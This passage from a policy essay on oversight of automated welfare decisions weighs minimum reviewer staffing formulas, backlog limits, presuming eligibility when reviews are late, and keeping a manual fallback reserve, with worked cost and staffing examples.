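AUTO-WELF proposes an algorithm ombudsman in each EU country to represent people affected by automated welfare, and a public European register of the systems, including simple software that the AI Act does not cover. The register could help outsiders find systems that need checking. An ombudsman who relied on complaints would miss errors that nobody noticed, so the office would be more useful if it had the power to draw random samples.

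### Minimum staffing and the case against it

An agency could also commit to a minimum number of reviewers that rises with the workload. The closest example in benefits is the US Social Security Administration's limit of 960 decisions a year for each judge. Under this limit, deciding 96,000 cases in a year takes at least 100 judges. But the limit does not require the agency to hire them, and if there are too few judges, cases wait. An agency that sets a minimum number of reviewers therefore also needs a limit on waiting times.

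If the minimum staffing level depends on the number of flagged cases, managers can lower it by making the software flag fewer. In the staffing example, reducing the flagged share from 5% to 1% would cut the required staff by about 17 people, whether or not the software had become more accurate. If the minimum depends on the total number of decisions, the agency has to keep the same staff even after the software improves. One solution is to count flagged cases but require an independent test before anyone changes the flagging threshold.

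Opponents of staffing rules worry that the rules will preserve jobs long after the work is gone. Suppose a law requires 58 reviewers, and better software then cuts flagged cases from 5% to 2% of decisions and appeals from 2% to 1%. The agency would need only 29 reviewers and would waste $2.3 million a year on the other 29. Pieroni and Rossello Roig raise the same objection to staffing minimums that protect purely routine work for too long.

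A law that makes reviewers check every output of accurate software could increase errors as well as waste money, because reviewers sometimes change correct decisions. Requiring a fixed number of case reviewers would also discourage an agency from moving them to checking samples of decisions or handling appeals, where they might do more good.

These objections are strong against a fixed headcount but weaker against a formula that an independent body recalculates every year from measured workloads. In the example, the required staff would fall from 58 to 29 once the improvement appeared in the data. The formula could count hours for all kinds of oversight, letting the agency choose the most useful mix, and it could expire after a few years unless the evidence supported renewing it. No agency appears to have tried such a formula for reviewers of automated benefit decisions, so its effects are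 unknown.

### Limits on the backlog

A limit on the backlog would work faster than a yearly staffing review. If unreviewed cases exceeded, say, four weeks of work, the agency would have to stop some of the software's decisions until staff caught up. In the example with only 40 staff, reviewers who gave each flagged case the full 30 minutes would finish about 115 a week while some 960 arrived, so the backlog would pass the limit within four days.

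If the agency pauses all decisions, people wait even longer for their money. It is safer to pause only decisions that harm claimants, such as ending a payment or demanding a debt. A ban on stopping payments while the queue was too long would have protected the New Zealanders who lost payments because of the 2026 backlog, though the ministry would have paid some people who no longer qualified.

Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban go further, suggesting that an agency presume applicants qualify when it cannot provide timely oversight and decisions are late. Medicaid, the American health insurance for people on low incomes, has a related rule for appeals. Recipients who request a hearing before a cut takes effect can generally keep their benefits until the appeal is decided.

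Presuming that people qualify can be expensive. Suppose 10,000 claims are two months late, the benefit is $500 a month, and one in five applicants does not qualify. The agency would pay out $10 million, including $2 million to people who were not entitled to it. Recovering that money could leave poor families in debt. But reviewing the claims on overtime, at half an hour each, would cost only about $500,000. Such a rule would therefore give the agency a strong financial reason to prevent the backlog, so it might seldom have to make the payments.

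Managers could still avoid the limit by telling reviewers to hurry, because rushed reviews prevent a backlog. The agency would need to record review times and sample reviewed cases to detect this.

### Working without the system

An agency that cannot decide cases by hand will find it very hard to switch off faulty software. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban recommend that staff be able to return efficiently to a process without AI, and Canada's directive requires contingency plans for high-impact systems. A plan does not guarantee enough staff to carry it out, as the shortage of caseworkers in Sweden's driving-licence department shows.

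Keeping enough staff to decide every case by hand would cancel the savings from automation, so finance ministries are unlikely to pay for it. In the example with a million decisions a year at half an hour each, the agency would have to employ about 417 caseworkers, most of whom would have nothing to do while the software worked.

A smaller reserve could still cover the most urgent cases. If 10% of decisions concern people who would otherwise have no income, the agency would have to decide about 8,300 of these cases a month, which would take some 4,200 hours. Its 58 reviewers have about 5,800 hours a month, so they could handle these cases if they postponed most of their other work. Existing recipients could keep receiving their last correct payment in the meantime. This arrangement would work for a month or two, but appeals and less urgent claims would pile up in a longer failure.

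The same people can serve as both reviewers and the reserve only if they can still decide ordinary claims and the agency has kept the forms, data access and payment tools they need to work without the software. A two-day practice exercise each year for all 58 would take about 930 hours and cost roughly $62,000. It would also show how many cases they can decide by hand, which the agency needs to know before it cuts more posts.
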